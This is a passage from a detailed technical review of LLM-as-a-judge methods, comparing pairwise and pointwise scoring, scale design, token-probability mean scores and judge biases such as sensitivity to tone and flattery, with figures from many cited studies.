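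Some of these margins are too small to mean much. With 1,132 items, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because all the items come from the same 80 two-turn questions.

### Whether comparison needs a stronger judge

Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the judge's strength. In their view, a second answer helps only if the judge is strong enough to use it as context, and a weak judge has to reason in writing first. They suggest that giving each answer a score can serve as a reasoning step, which would explain why small judges did well at pairwise scoring even without writing an explanation.

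Their own figures are also consistent with another explanation, that small models may struggle to give a bare verdict of A or B rather than to use two answers at once. On MT-Bench without reasoning, Mistral-7B got 74.0% when it scored answers alone and 80.4% when it scored both in one prompt, so a weak judge benefited from seeing the second answer. Its accuracy fell to 65.5% only when it had to name a winner straight away. A strong judge can also do worse with both answers in view. On RewardBench's hard chat category, GPT-4o without reasoning scored 79.8% when it rated answers alone and 70.8% with pairwise scoring.

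The 33.4% for Prometheus-2-7B is especially puzzling because it is well below chance. Missing verdicts can't explain it, since Wang and colleagues counted those as ties. Kim and colleagues had trained the model to write feedback before every verdict, so it wasn't trained to give a choice alone. But this can be only part of the reason, because they had trained it the same way for scores, and its scores without an explanation were better than the ones it gave after writing one.

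The results of Liusie and colleagues also seem to conflict with the judge-strength account, since their small judges did far better at comparing. But the studies differ in too many ways to settle the matter, including the models, the tasks and how the researchers read the scores.

A good test would use several sizes of model from one family, with the same training and prompts. If Wang and colleagues are right, the advantage of comparison over scoring should grow with model size. Better comparisons alone wouldn't show this, because larger models may improve equally at scoring. Another test would use longer answers. If weak judges struggle to handle two answers at once, extra length should hurt their comparisons more than their scores. Researchers could also ask a small judge to score two answers and choose between them in the same prompt, varying the order of the tasks, to see whether it chooses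 better after scoring.

### Newer judges and other tasks

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* describes a 2026 experiment with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of answers. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100, then compared the answers in each pair directly, with ties allowed. In 3,662 pairs, the two scores were equal although the reference label favoured one answer. GPT-5 named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs when it compared them directly, and its accuracy was 78.5%. If ties count as half correct, the scores would be 50% accurate here. So even on a scale with 101 values, a much newer judge still had useful preferences that its scores didn't show. This result overstates the general advantage of comparison because it covers only pairs in which scoring had failed to separate the answers.

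*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested pairwise and pointwise judgments of replies meant to counter hateful posts. The researchers converted each model's scores into pairwise labels and measured both formats against the same reference labels. Agreement did not differ significantly between the formats, either for comparisons within the same instance (p = 0.073) or across instances (p = 0.188). Many models gave every reply the same score, which reduced their pointwise agreement to chance level. Since comparison still had no significant lead, many of the pairwise verdicts can't have been much better than chance.

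In the counterspeech results for pairwise evaluation across instances, the larger model of a family agreed better with the reference labels in 59 of 72 cases. Within the same instance, it did so in 46 of 72, with the Mistral and Command R families as exceptions. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, but their account also predicts that size helps comparison more than scoring.

On the maths and code problems in RewardBench, GPT-4o did better with pairwise than pointwise judgment. Each problem had one preferred and one rejected answer, so this result may not apply to grading schoolwork, which requires partial credit. Pointwise judgment could plausibly do better at marking maths, since a teacher has a mark scheme and needs a mark for each pupil.

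In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four judges, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, mark 224 real exam answers by high-school students. Each judge had a reference solution and a step-by-step mark scheme. The best judge gave exactly the expert's mark on 37.9% of answers and was at least two points off on 26.3%. On a sample of 50 answers, a second human marker matched the first on 82%.

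These judges scored answers only one at a time, so the experiment can't show whether comparison would have worked better. Exact agreement is also a much harder test than choosing a winner, because even a judge that is equally lenient to every student fails it. Mao and colleagues found that the judges were often too lenient, for instance when giving partial credit after a calculation error.

In the control experiment, the same judges marked solutions that language models had written to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro's exact agreement was 67.6% on these, up from 37.7% on the human-written solutions. Preference benchmarks consist largely of model-written answers, so a format that works well on them may work less well on human answers.

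### How the human labels affect the result

MT-Bench's voters saw two answers side by side, and every item in RewardBench pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. This may favour pairwise judges. Some omissions, such as a failure to mention leap years, are easy to miss without a fuller answer for comparison. A pairwise judge can therefore agree with the label more often than one that scores each answer alone, even if a person reading only the weaker answer would have been satisfied with it.

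The summary datasets are some evidence against this worry. Their labels are mostly ratings of individual texts, and Liusie and colleagues still found that comparison did better than scoring, although scoring had the handicaps described above. A cleaner experiment would have the same people both rate and choose between the same answers, then test each judge format against each kind of label. If the label format matters, pairwise judges should lose some or all of their advantage when the target is a rating.

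Measuring accuracy against human labels also treats those labels as firmer than they are. When voters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. The voters said it was in 75% of these cases, and they were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

Wang and colleagues kept only the MT-Bench items with a unanimous winner, which avoided some of this uncertainty but removed 38% of the items, including many of the close cases. Even the remaining labels may be unreliable. The full set has 3,355 human judgments for 1,814 items, fewer than two per item on average, so some of the "unanimous" items must have had only one voter.

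Leaving out close pairs could favor either format. Close answers are the most likely to get equal scores, so removing them may hide a weakness of pointwise scoring. It may also hide a weakness of pairwise judgment, because presentation order changes the verdict most easily when answers are close. Accuracy on pairs with split votes can't show which format is better, because those pairs have no agreed winner. Researchers could instead collect more votes on each close pair and check which format better predicts the share of people who prefer each answer.

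## How scores bunch together and what the choice of scale changes

Pointwise judges rarely use their whole scale. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate news summaries from 1 to 100 and collected 64,000 scores. Most fell between 70 and 100, and very few were below 60. Round numbers were also much more common than others, with far more 90s and 95s than 92s. Stureborg and colleagues point out that teachers often leave the bottom of the scale unused and that people favour round numbers, so the models may have learned both patterns from human writing.

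GPT-4o has the same preference for round numbers. When Wang and colleagues had it explain its view before scoring MT-Bench answers from 1 to 99, it gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 3.6%, compared with 0.2% for the numbers on either side. The scale contains 19 multiples of 5, so together they received about 68% of the probability.

Weak answers often get high scores as well. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges often scored the preferred answer in a pair above 8 out of 10, but two of them also gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored the preferred answer strictly higher in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%.

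Bunched scores can be correct, since ten excellent answers should all score highly. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports bunched scores for reference translations and summaries, which are meant to be good. In a follow-up test, every judge gave lower and more varied scores to the output of real systems. But bunching can also depend on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, two GPT-OSS models spread their scores across a 1–10 scale, while two Qwen3 models gave the same solutions mostly scores near 10.

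### What ties do to a ranking

Suppose people rank ten answers from best to worst, and a judge scores them like this:

| Human rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The judge never puts a worse answer above a better one. But the six 8s produce 15 tied pairs and the two 9s produce another, so it orders only 29 of the 45 pairs. With ties counted as neither agreement nor disagreement:

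τ = (29 − 0) / 45 ≈ 0.64

A judge that gave all ten answers different scores but ordered eight pairs wrongly would have the same tau. A common variant, tau-b, adjusts for ties by dividing by √(45 × 29) instead of 45, which gives 0.80. Spearman's rho, with tied answers sharing their average rank, is 0.88. The same scores can therefore look mediocre or very good depending on which correlation a researcher reports.

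Ties matter most when someone needs the single best answer, because if two answers both score 9, the scores give no basis for choosing between them. They matter less in a benchmark average. A model's mean over the 160 replies in MT-Bench can fall between whole numbers, so two models that tie on most questions can still get different averages.

### Five, ten or a hundred levels

Adding levels to the scale is the obvious way to reduce ties, but it's less clear whether this improves agreement with people. Stureborg and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with expert ratings on SummEval, averaging Kendall's tau over four summary qualities. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six LLM judges score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on three scales.

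Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike a rank correlation, it falls if the judge is consistently too generous. If people give three answers scores of 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is 1 but the ICC is 0.67.

| Scale | Stureborg and colleagues, SummEval (tau) | Li and colleagues, SummEval (ICC) | MT-Bench (ICC) | All six benchmarks (ICC) |
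|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 or 0–5 | 0.339 | 0.582 | 0.517 | 0.853 |
| 1–10 or 0–10 | 0.428 | 0.463 | 0.570 | 0.805 |
| 1–100 or 0–100 | 0.383 | 0.567 | 0.470 | 0.840 |

On SummEval, the ten-point scale gave the best result in one study and the worst in the other, but the studies measured different things. Stureborg and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 put summaries in the same order as a fixed set of expert ratings. Li and colleagues tested whether the judges gave the same scores as people using the same scale, so the human scores changed with the scale too. The students agreed with one another slightly less on the 0–10 scale (0.941) than on 0–5 (0.957), which may explain part of the judges' lower agreement with them on 0–10.

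Li and colleagues also allowed fractional scores on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so their experiment tests the range of the scale, not the number of levels. Stureborg and colleagues did test the number of levels. When they let GPT-4 use thirds of a point on the 1–5 scale, its average tau rose from 0.339 to 0.413, close to the result for 1–10. This suggests that five whole numbers were too few for GPT-4, although going from 10 levels to 100 didn't help.

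Li and colleagues recommend a 0–5 scale based on the combined result, but I wouldn't treat that as a general rule, because each benchmark had only 25 items and a different scale did best on MT-Bench.

Even the numbers assigned to the levels can matter. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) kept five levels but numbered them differently. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings of summary coherence.

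| Labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 1–5 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 2–6 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 3–7 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

Models from the same family were biased towards similar scores. On the 2–6 scale, the Llama models tended to give 4 and the smaller Qwen models tended to give 2. Fujinuma partly cancelled this shared bias by taking the main model's log-probability for each score and subtracting a weighted log-probability from a smaller model in the same family. This raised Qwen2.5-14B's average correlation over the four ranges from 0.39 to 0.44, but it made almost no difference on the usual 1–5 scale.

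These models have at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger judges seem less sensitive to the numbers used for the scale. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) compares scores on a five-point scale with scores on a deliberately odd range, 0.74 to 1.48, after converting both to a common scale. Stronger judges generally changed their scores less. For six of them, a correct answer to a science or maths problem had a 91% to 93% chance of scoring higher than an incorrect one.

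### Ties with 9 and 99 levels

Wang and colleagues measured how many ties a finer scale removes. They computed scores in two ways, as the judge's most probable score and as its probability-weighted average rounded to a whole number. The table shows the share of RewardBench pairs that tied when the judges gave no written reasoning.

| Judge | Score used | 9 levels | 99 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Most probable | 17% | 20% |
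| GPT-4o | Rounded average | 16% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Most probable | 35% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rounded average | 26% | 7% |

The extra levels didn't reduce ties in GPT-4o's most probable scores, probably because the same few round numbers kept coming up. An average weighted by probability can fall between those numbers. If GPT-4o gives 85 and 90 equal probability for one answer but favours 90 for another, the most probable score might be 90 for both, but the averages differ.

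Many of the ties hid a real preference. When two answers tied on GPT-4o's most probable score with nine levels, the unrounded averages pointed to the right answer 72% of the time. Moving to 99 levels raised the accuracy of the rounded average from 85.2% to 86.5% but lowered that of the most probable score from 84.0% to 81.7%. When the prompt had GPT-4o write out its reasoning first, however, the same change reduced ties on the most probable score from 13% to 9% and raised its accuracy by a point.

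### How many options to give a pairwise judge

Pairwise judges also use a scale, though a short one. Wang and colleagues compared scales with two options (A or B), three (with a tie) and five (with slight and significant preferences). Each cell gives the percentage accuracy with written reasoning, then without it.

| Options | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench |
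|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.6 / 90.5 | 87.3 / 85.9 | 74.2 / 68.6 | 80.0 / 76.5 |
| 3 | 88.9 / 90.4 | 86.6 / 85.4 | 73.2 / 66.3 | 78.1 / 70.8 |
| 5 | 88.8 / 89.5 | 84.7 / 85.8 | 70.0 / 58.5 | 77.1 / 64.8 |

Two options worked best overall. Llama's accuracy fell every time it had more choices, by up to 11.7 points, but the differences for GPT-4o were mostly small and not always in the same direction. The test favoured the two-option prompt because every item had a clear winner, so declaring a tie was never correct.

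More options may help estimate how divided people are. Wang and colleagues measured how closely GPT-4o's verdicts matched the average vote on all 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons, including those with split votes. Five options without reasoning gave the smallest squared error (0.087, compared with 0.101 for two options).

### Right order, wrong numbers

Scores can be in the right order but badly calibrated, meaning they don't match the human scores they should predict. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve judges marked essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B was 30 points more generous than the human markers on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points harsher.

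The judges' scores also bunched toward the middle of the scale. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this may be regression to the mean, since human markers probably overrated some of the essays they marked highest.

The order of the scores can also be more stable than their values. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, changing the prompt template shifted the scores of the two GPT-OSS judges, but the rankings under different templates correlated above 0.9. Each score was an average of 64 calls, which removed most of the random noise.

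In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) argues that LLM judges are better at ordering answers than at measuring their quality. He reanalysed 480 answers that GPT-4.1-nano had scored. The judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with the reference scores, and 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85. Sood then compared every pair of answers with different reference scores. When the judge's scores also differed, they put the pair in the same order as the reference scores 73.6% of the time.

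The reference scores came from GPT-5, not from people, so the result measures how well a small model agrees with a larger one from the same company. The 73.6% also excludes the pairs that GPT-4.1-nano scored as ties, about 40% of them. Counting those ties as half right lowers the figure to 64.1%.

That is almost exactly what a correlation of 0.39 would lead us to expect. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance that they put a random pair in the same order is:

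½ + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.39 this is about 63%. So the two headline figures mostly describe the same moderate agreement, and the second looks better because it leaves out the ties. They don't show that the judge is much better at ordering than at scoring. The judge never saw two answers together, so this test can't show whether pairwise prompts would have done better.

Most of these pairs also compared answers to different questions. Sood ran a smaller test on 49 pairs in which both answers were to the same question, and the judge was right on 22 of the 26 pairs it didn't tie. But 18 of those 26 included an answer from a deliberately unhelpful model, and the judge got all 18 right. It was right on four of the other eight, no better than chance.

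### Ways to improve the scores

Developers can describe what each score means, as Kim and colleagues do in *Prometheus 2*. A description such as "correct, but leaves out an important step" gives the judge a reason to use the middle of the scale. A direct test would give one judge the same answers with and without the descriptions. The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. The judges in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* used variants of the Prometheus template, whose standard form describes every level, and their scores still bunched near the top. Mao and colleagues' judges were often too lenient when marking students' maths, even with a step-by-step mark scheme.

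Another option is to put an example answer for each score in the prompt. This should help if the judge's problem is that it has nothing to compare an answer with, but it makes every prompt longer, and the judge may copy superficial features of the examples. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, tried adding human-scored examples and found that this did worse than correcting the scores afterwards.

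Their own method is a correction of this kind. It assumes that each answer has a hidden quality z, and that cutoffs along this line separate one score from the next. In simplified form, with cₖ as the cutoff just above score k:

P(score ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(cₖ − z))

The judge and the human raters can have different cutoffs. Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, and the cutoff between scores of 3 and 4 is at 0 for the judge but at 2 for people. The judge then has a 73% chance of giving at least a 4, while a person has a 27% chance. A small sample of human scores is enough to estimate the human cutoffs, and the model can then predict human scores for new answers.

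Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on six judges with 20 to 320 human labels. The corrected judgments were more accurate and better calibrated than the raw ones for both five-point scores and Chatbot Arena votes. Ordinary logistic regression also improved on the raw judgments, but did less well on the five-point scores.

The basic version of this correction changes the numbers but not the order of the hidden qualities, so it can't help a judge that ranks the wrong answers higher. The human sample also has to resemble the answers the judge will score later. Gemini 3 Pro marked model-written maths solutions far more accurately than students' work, so a correction based on model-written solutions could easily fail on students' work.

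Criteria drawn from earlier comparisons are meant to give a pointwise judge some of the benefits of seeing several answers. In *SCAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), several models first answer the question. The judge compares their answers, lists the differences that matter and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 100. It then uses these criteria to score every new answer separately. For the question about leap years, the comparison might produce a criterion for explaining why the extra day comes every four years, which a judge reading only Y might not check.

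| Method, with DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain scoring | 56.9% |
| Criteria written without seeing any answers | 61.3% |
| Criteria from comparing one model's answers | 59.7% |
| Criteria from comparing several models' answers | 64.7% |
| The same, plus a baseline answer in the prompt | 69.6% |

Asking for criteria alone accounted for 4.4 points of the improvement, and comparing answers from several models added 3.3. Comparing answers from a single model did worse than using no answers, perhaps because they were too similar to reveal much. The full method also helped the three other judges, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy from 61.2% to 72.0%.

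The largest single gain, 5.0 points, came from letting the judge read the baseline answer, which it had already assessed, while scoring the new one. This gives the method some of the advantage of comparison, but it still needs only one scoring call per answer once the criteria are ready.

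## Reading a continuous score from token probabilities

When a judge model gives an answer a 4, it has also computed a probability for 3, 5 and every other score it could have written. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a number, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Most researchers keep only the most probable score, the mode. The mean readout averages all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, so it can separate many answers that would tie on the mode.

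### From probabilities to a score

Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, had GPT-4o-mini rate journal articles from 1* to 4*, the scale used in the UK's national research assessment. One reply was "Score: 3*", and the interface also returned the five most probable tokens at the position of the "3". These were "3" with a probability of 99.68%, "2" with 0.32%, "4" with 0.005%, a space, and the word "three". Thelwall and Yang ignored the last two and divided the other three probabilities by their sum so that they added up to 1. They gave 1* a probability of zero because "1" wasn't among the five tokens. They then multiplied each score by its probability and added the results, which gave 2.997.

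If q(s) is the probability of the token for score s, and both sums run over the valid scores only:

p(s) = q(s) / Σ q(t)

mean = Σ s · p(s)

The division matters when a judge gives much of its probability to tokens that aren't scores. Suppose it gives 40% to "4", 40% to "5" and 20% to "The", the start of a sentence. The weighted sum is 3.6, which is lower than either score, and dividing it by 0.8, the total probability of the two scores, gives a mean of 4.5.

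Here are two answers that tie on the mode but not on the mean:

| Answer | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.10 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |

The second answer has a higher mean because it is more likely to get a 5 and less likely to get a 3. *TrustJudge* (2025) attributes many conflicts between a judge's scores and its own comparisons to the information lost by taking the mode. Taking the mean also loses some information, since an answer certain to get a 4 has the same mean as one with an even chance of a 3 or a 5.

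Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) made early use of the weighted mean in *G-EVAL*. They had noticed that one score, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominated, and that models usually gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. On SummEval, the weighted mean raised GPT-3.5's average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401. GPT-4's rose only from 0.502 to 0.514, and its Kendall's tau fell from 0.446 to 0.418. They attributed the higher tau without probabilities to ties. This explanation could hold for tau-b, whose adjustment for ties can favor a judge that gives close answers the same score.

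### How much the mean helps

Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough test, using the four judges and two preference datasets described earlier. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. These cases covered scoring and comparison, with and without written reasoning. The table shows accuracy in per cent for pointwise scoring on a nine-point scale without reasoning. The last column shows results for a variant that penalises uncertainty.

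| Judge | Dataset | Mode | Mean | Risk-averse mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 84.0 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 80.5 | 83.2 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 72.2 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 71.9 | 81.5 | 81.4 |

Nearly all of the mean's improvement over the mode comes from breaking ties. On the RewardBench pairs where the mode picked a winner, its accuracy was within 0.2 points of the mean's for both judges. GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of pairs, and its mean was right on 72% of those. Since a tie counts as half correct, the mean gained 22 points on the tied pairs, which accounts for about 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 points of the 4-point overall gain.

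Breaking ties helps only if the judge's slight preference is usually right. On RewardBench's hard chat category, the mean did worse than the mode in slightly more than half of the cases. Mistral-7B's accuracy at pairwise choice with reasoning fell from 51.0% with the mode to 39.3% with the mean. The 51.0% probably came largely from verdicts that flipped with the order of the answers and so counted as ties, not from guessing. The mean turned those ties into verdicts, most of them wrong.

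Thelwall and Yang found a small improvement on a much larger set, 96,800 articles. They correlated GPT-4o-mini's scores with the average rating of each article's department, because the individual ratings from the national assessment no longer exist. The weighted mean did best in 24 of 34 subject areas, which contained 98% of the articles. In the arts and humanities, it did best in only three of ten areas.

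Asking the model to state its own percentages for the four scores worked much worse than reading the token probabilities. In the health and life sciences, more than half of the replies were the same list: 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. When the model gave a 3* that 40% chance, it awarded a 3* more than 90% of the time. The token probabilities matched its actual scores much more closely.

### Why written reasoning narrows the distribution

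A judge that explains its view before scoring usually has little uncertainty left when it reaches the score. Answer Y in the leap-year example was correct but incomplete. In its explanation, the judge might praise the answer's accuracy and then give it an 8, or focus on what is missing and then give it a 6. If the two explanations are equally likely at the start, the average score is 7. But once the judge has written one of them, nearly all the probability goes to the score that fits it.

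*G-VEval* (2024), a method for judging image and video captions, expresses this as an average over all the explanations R that the judge could have written:

p(s) = Σ p(s | R) · p(R)

Reading the probabilities after a single explanation gives only one term of this sum. It approximates the full sum well if other explanations would have led to nearly the same average score.

Wang and colleagues measured the narrowing as the average standard deviation of the judge's distribution, after converting every scale to run from 0 to 1.

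| Judge | Method | RewardBench, with reasoning | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with reasoning | MT-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Scoring alone | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
| | Pairwise scoring | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| | Pairwise choice | 0.002 | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Scoring alone | 0.060 | 0.101 | 0.068 | 0.093 |
| | Pairwise scoring | 0.054 | 0.106 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
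| | Pairwise choice | 0.215 | 0.318 | 0.186 | 0.331 |

The distribution was wider without reasoning in every case. When GPT-4o scored MT-Bench answers one at a time, the standard deviation was about 0.9 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.3 with it.

Removing the reasoning raised pointwise accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points when the score was the mean of the token distribution, but by only 1.4 points when it was the mode. The larger gain for the mean suggests that most of the benefit came from the distribution becoming wider, since removing bad explanations should have improved both by similar amounts. But the gain was mostly in the small judges. GPT-4o's accuracy with the mean rose by 0.6 points on RewardBench and fell by 0.4 points on MT-Bench.

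Reasoning can still improve the judgment. In Thelwall and Yang's study, a prompt that let the model discuss an article before scoring it did better than the most probable score from a score-only prompt. The score-only prompt did better overall when they used the weighted mean instead. Liu, Iter and colleagues compromised by having the judge write a general list of evaluation steps for each criterion, then including that list in every scoring prompt and asking for the score alone. The list guides the judge without giving a view of any particular answer.

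Wang and colleagues tested no reasoning models as judges. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before replying. A reasoning model probably makes most of its decision before it reaches the score token, so the probabilities there may show little of its uncertainty. Averaging its scores over several runs should capture more of that uncertainty, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this either.

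### Penalising uncertain scores

The risk-averse mean lowers an answer's score if the judge sees a real chance that the answer is much worse than its average suggests. For a score X with mean m, it is:

m − √E[max(m − X, 0)²]

The term after the minus sign is like a standard deviation that counts only the scores below the mean. It is 0.50 and 0.40 for the two answers that tied on a mode of 4, which lowers their means from 4.10 and 4.35 to 3.60 and 3.95.

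The penalty can also reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose one answer is certain to get a 4, while another has a 60% chance of a 5, a 15% chance of a 4 and a 25% chance of a 2. The second has the higher mean, 4.10, but its risk-averse mean is 3.05, below the first answer's 4. This reversal makes sense if the 2 reflects a suspected factual error, because people may well reject an otherwise excellent answer for one serious mistake.

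The penalty had little effect. It added 0.4 points to GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench and 0.6 to Llama's in the test without reasoning, and GPT-4o's gain disappeared on a 99-point scale. Using the mean instead of the mode improves accuracy far more.

### Averaging both orders before choosing a winner

The pairwise counterpart of taking the mean is to average the judge's probabilities over both orders before choosing a winner. In the earlier example, X had a 90% chance of winning when shown first and a 40% chance when shown second. The average is 65%, so X wins, whereas the two separate verdicts would contradict each other and count as a tie.

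For Llama-3.1-8B with three options and written reasoning, averaging first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. So a small judge can still have a useful preference even when its verdicts keep flipping. GPT-4o, which had far fewer contradictions to resolve, gained only 0.3 points on RewardBench with reasoning.

Choosing a winner this way worsens calibration. On RewardBench, Llama's squared error rose from 0.240 to 0.265, because a confident wrong verdict adds more error than a tie. Wang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the mean, which keeps the strength of the preference. Accuracy was 73.2% whether they combined the two orders before or after taking the mean, and the squared error was 0.222 and 0.207 respectively.

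### Missing probabilities and longer scores

These methods need an interface that returns token probabilities, which not every provider offers. Gemini's interface did not return them when Thelwall and Yang wrote in 2025. Others return only the most probable tokens, which is enough for a five-point scale but can leave out part of a longer one. When GPT-4o scored on a 99-point scale without reasoning, the 20 tokens that OpenAI's interface gave Wang and colleagues covered about 90% of the probability. Leaving out scores can shift the mean, especially if the missing scores are all at one end of the scale.

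The software also has to find the token that contains the verdict. The first token of "Score: 3*" is "Score", and an explanation may mention several numbers before the final one. When the prompt fixed no format, Wang and colleagues used the last position where valid verdicts had more than half the probability. If they found none, they recorded a tie for a comparison and a score of 1 otherwise, so a judge that often ignores the format would look harsher than it is.

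A score such as 85 may be one token or two, depending on the model. If the model splits it, the probability of "8" alone includes every score that starts with 8. For answers longer than one token, *JET* (2026) computes the probability of each token given the ones before it. If "8" has a probability of 0.6 and "5" has a probability of 0.5 after "8", the probability of 85 is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Covering the whole scale this way takes extra computation, because the model has to process each possible beginning separately.

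### Repeated sampling

If the probabilities are hidden, researchers can ask the same question many times and count how often each score appears. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available in 2023, so Liu, Iter and colleagues drew 20 scores for each summary. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 1, so that each score should appear about as often as the model's probabilities imply. At a temperature of 0, the model would nearly always repeat the most likely score. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) also uses 20 samples at temperature 1.

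Twenty samples give only a rough estimate. For the two answers with means of 4.10 and 4.35, the difference between the sampled averages has a standard error of about 0.2, almost as large as the true difference of 0.25. The samples would put the answers in the wrong order about 9% of the time and leave them tied another 5%. A single call that returns the probabilities avoids this noise and costs much less.

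Sampling has an advantage when the judge reasons before scoring, because each run can produce a different explanation. Researchers can also combine the two methods by reading the probabilities in each of several runs and averaging the resulting mean scores. Thelwall and Yang recommend five runs for rating articles. Even with their score-only prompt, identical requests produced different probabilities, such as 82% for a 3* in some runs and 92% in others.

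### Whether the probabilities match human opinion

When a judge gives a score of 4 a probability of 90%, it may not be right 90% of the time, and 90% of people may not give a 4. This mismatch matters less for ranking. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, point out that someone who can review only a fixed number of answers needs them in the right order, and any transformation that preserves the order selects the same answers. But with more than two possible scores, distorted probabilities can change the order of the answers' mean scores.

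In severe cases, a model favours the same label almost regardless of the input. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) recommends checking how often each label appears before concluding that a model can't do a task. If one label dominates, a small correction estimated from unlabelled examples may reveal an ability that wasn't visible in the raw predictions. The same check would suit a pairwise judge that nearly always replies "A".

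Token probabilities can also leave out information the model has. Gulati and Wunder had three open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, judge their own solutions to maths problems by answering yes or no. They compared the probability of "yes" with the score from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations just before the verdict. When they reviewed only the 5% of solutions that each method scored lowest, the probe caught more of the errors in all six tests, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. But the probe needed training on solutions already marked right or wrong, and it did worse on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

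Wang and colleagues found that the spread of GPT-4o's distribution correlated only weakly (0.19 to 0.27) with the spread of human votes on MT-Bench. On HelpSteer2, a dataset where several people rate each answer, GPT-4o's full distribution was closer to the human ratings than its most probable score was, on all five qualities they tested. Using the full distribution brought little improvement on MT-Bench's pairwise votes.

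Some researchers now try to make judges match the full distribution of human ratings. If two of five people give an answer a 3 and three give it a 4, the target is 40% on 3 and 60% on 4, not a single 4. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains the judge directly on such distributions. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) leaves the judge's weights unchanged and alters its internal activations partway through the computation. The targets are imprecise, because with five raters, one person changing their rating moves 20% of the distribution to another score.

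## Experiments that add irrelevant features to an answer

A judge can agree with people for the wrong reasons, for example by rewarding a confident tone that good answers often have. Tripathi and colleagues tested for this by adding irrelevant features to answers, and found that pairwise comparisons were much easier to sway than pointwise scores.

### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

They call it "distracted evaluation" when a judge told to assess one criterion changes its verdict because of something else. They tested three distractors (an assertive tone, wordiness and flattery) on two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

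In the first experiment, the judge assessed only whether an answer followed formatting rules. The researchers adapted 400 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a simple program can check. One prompt asked whether the Arctic is very cold for most of the year. It required bullet points and more than five capitalised words, and banned the words "yes" and "no". GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed the rules, then restyled it. The assertive version called the Arctic "no place for the faint of heart", while the flattering one began by praising the user's "excellent observation".

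Both versions followed the same rules, so the right verdict was a tie. The judges gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases. In side-by-side comparisons, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties.

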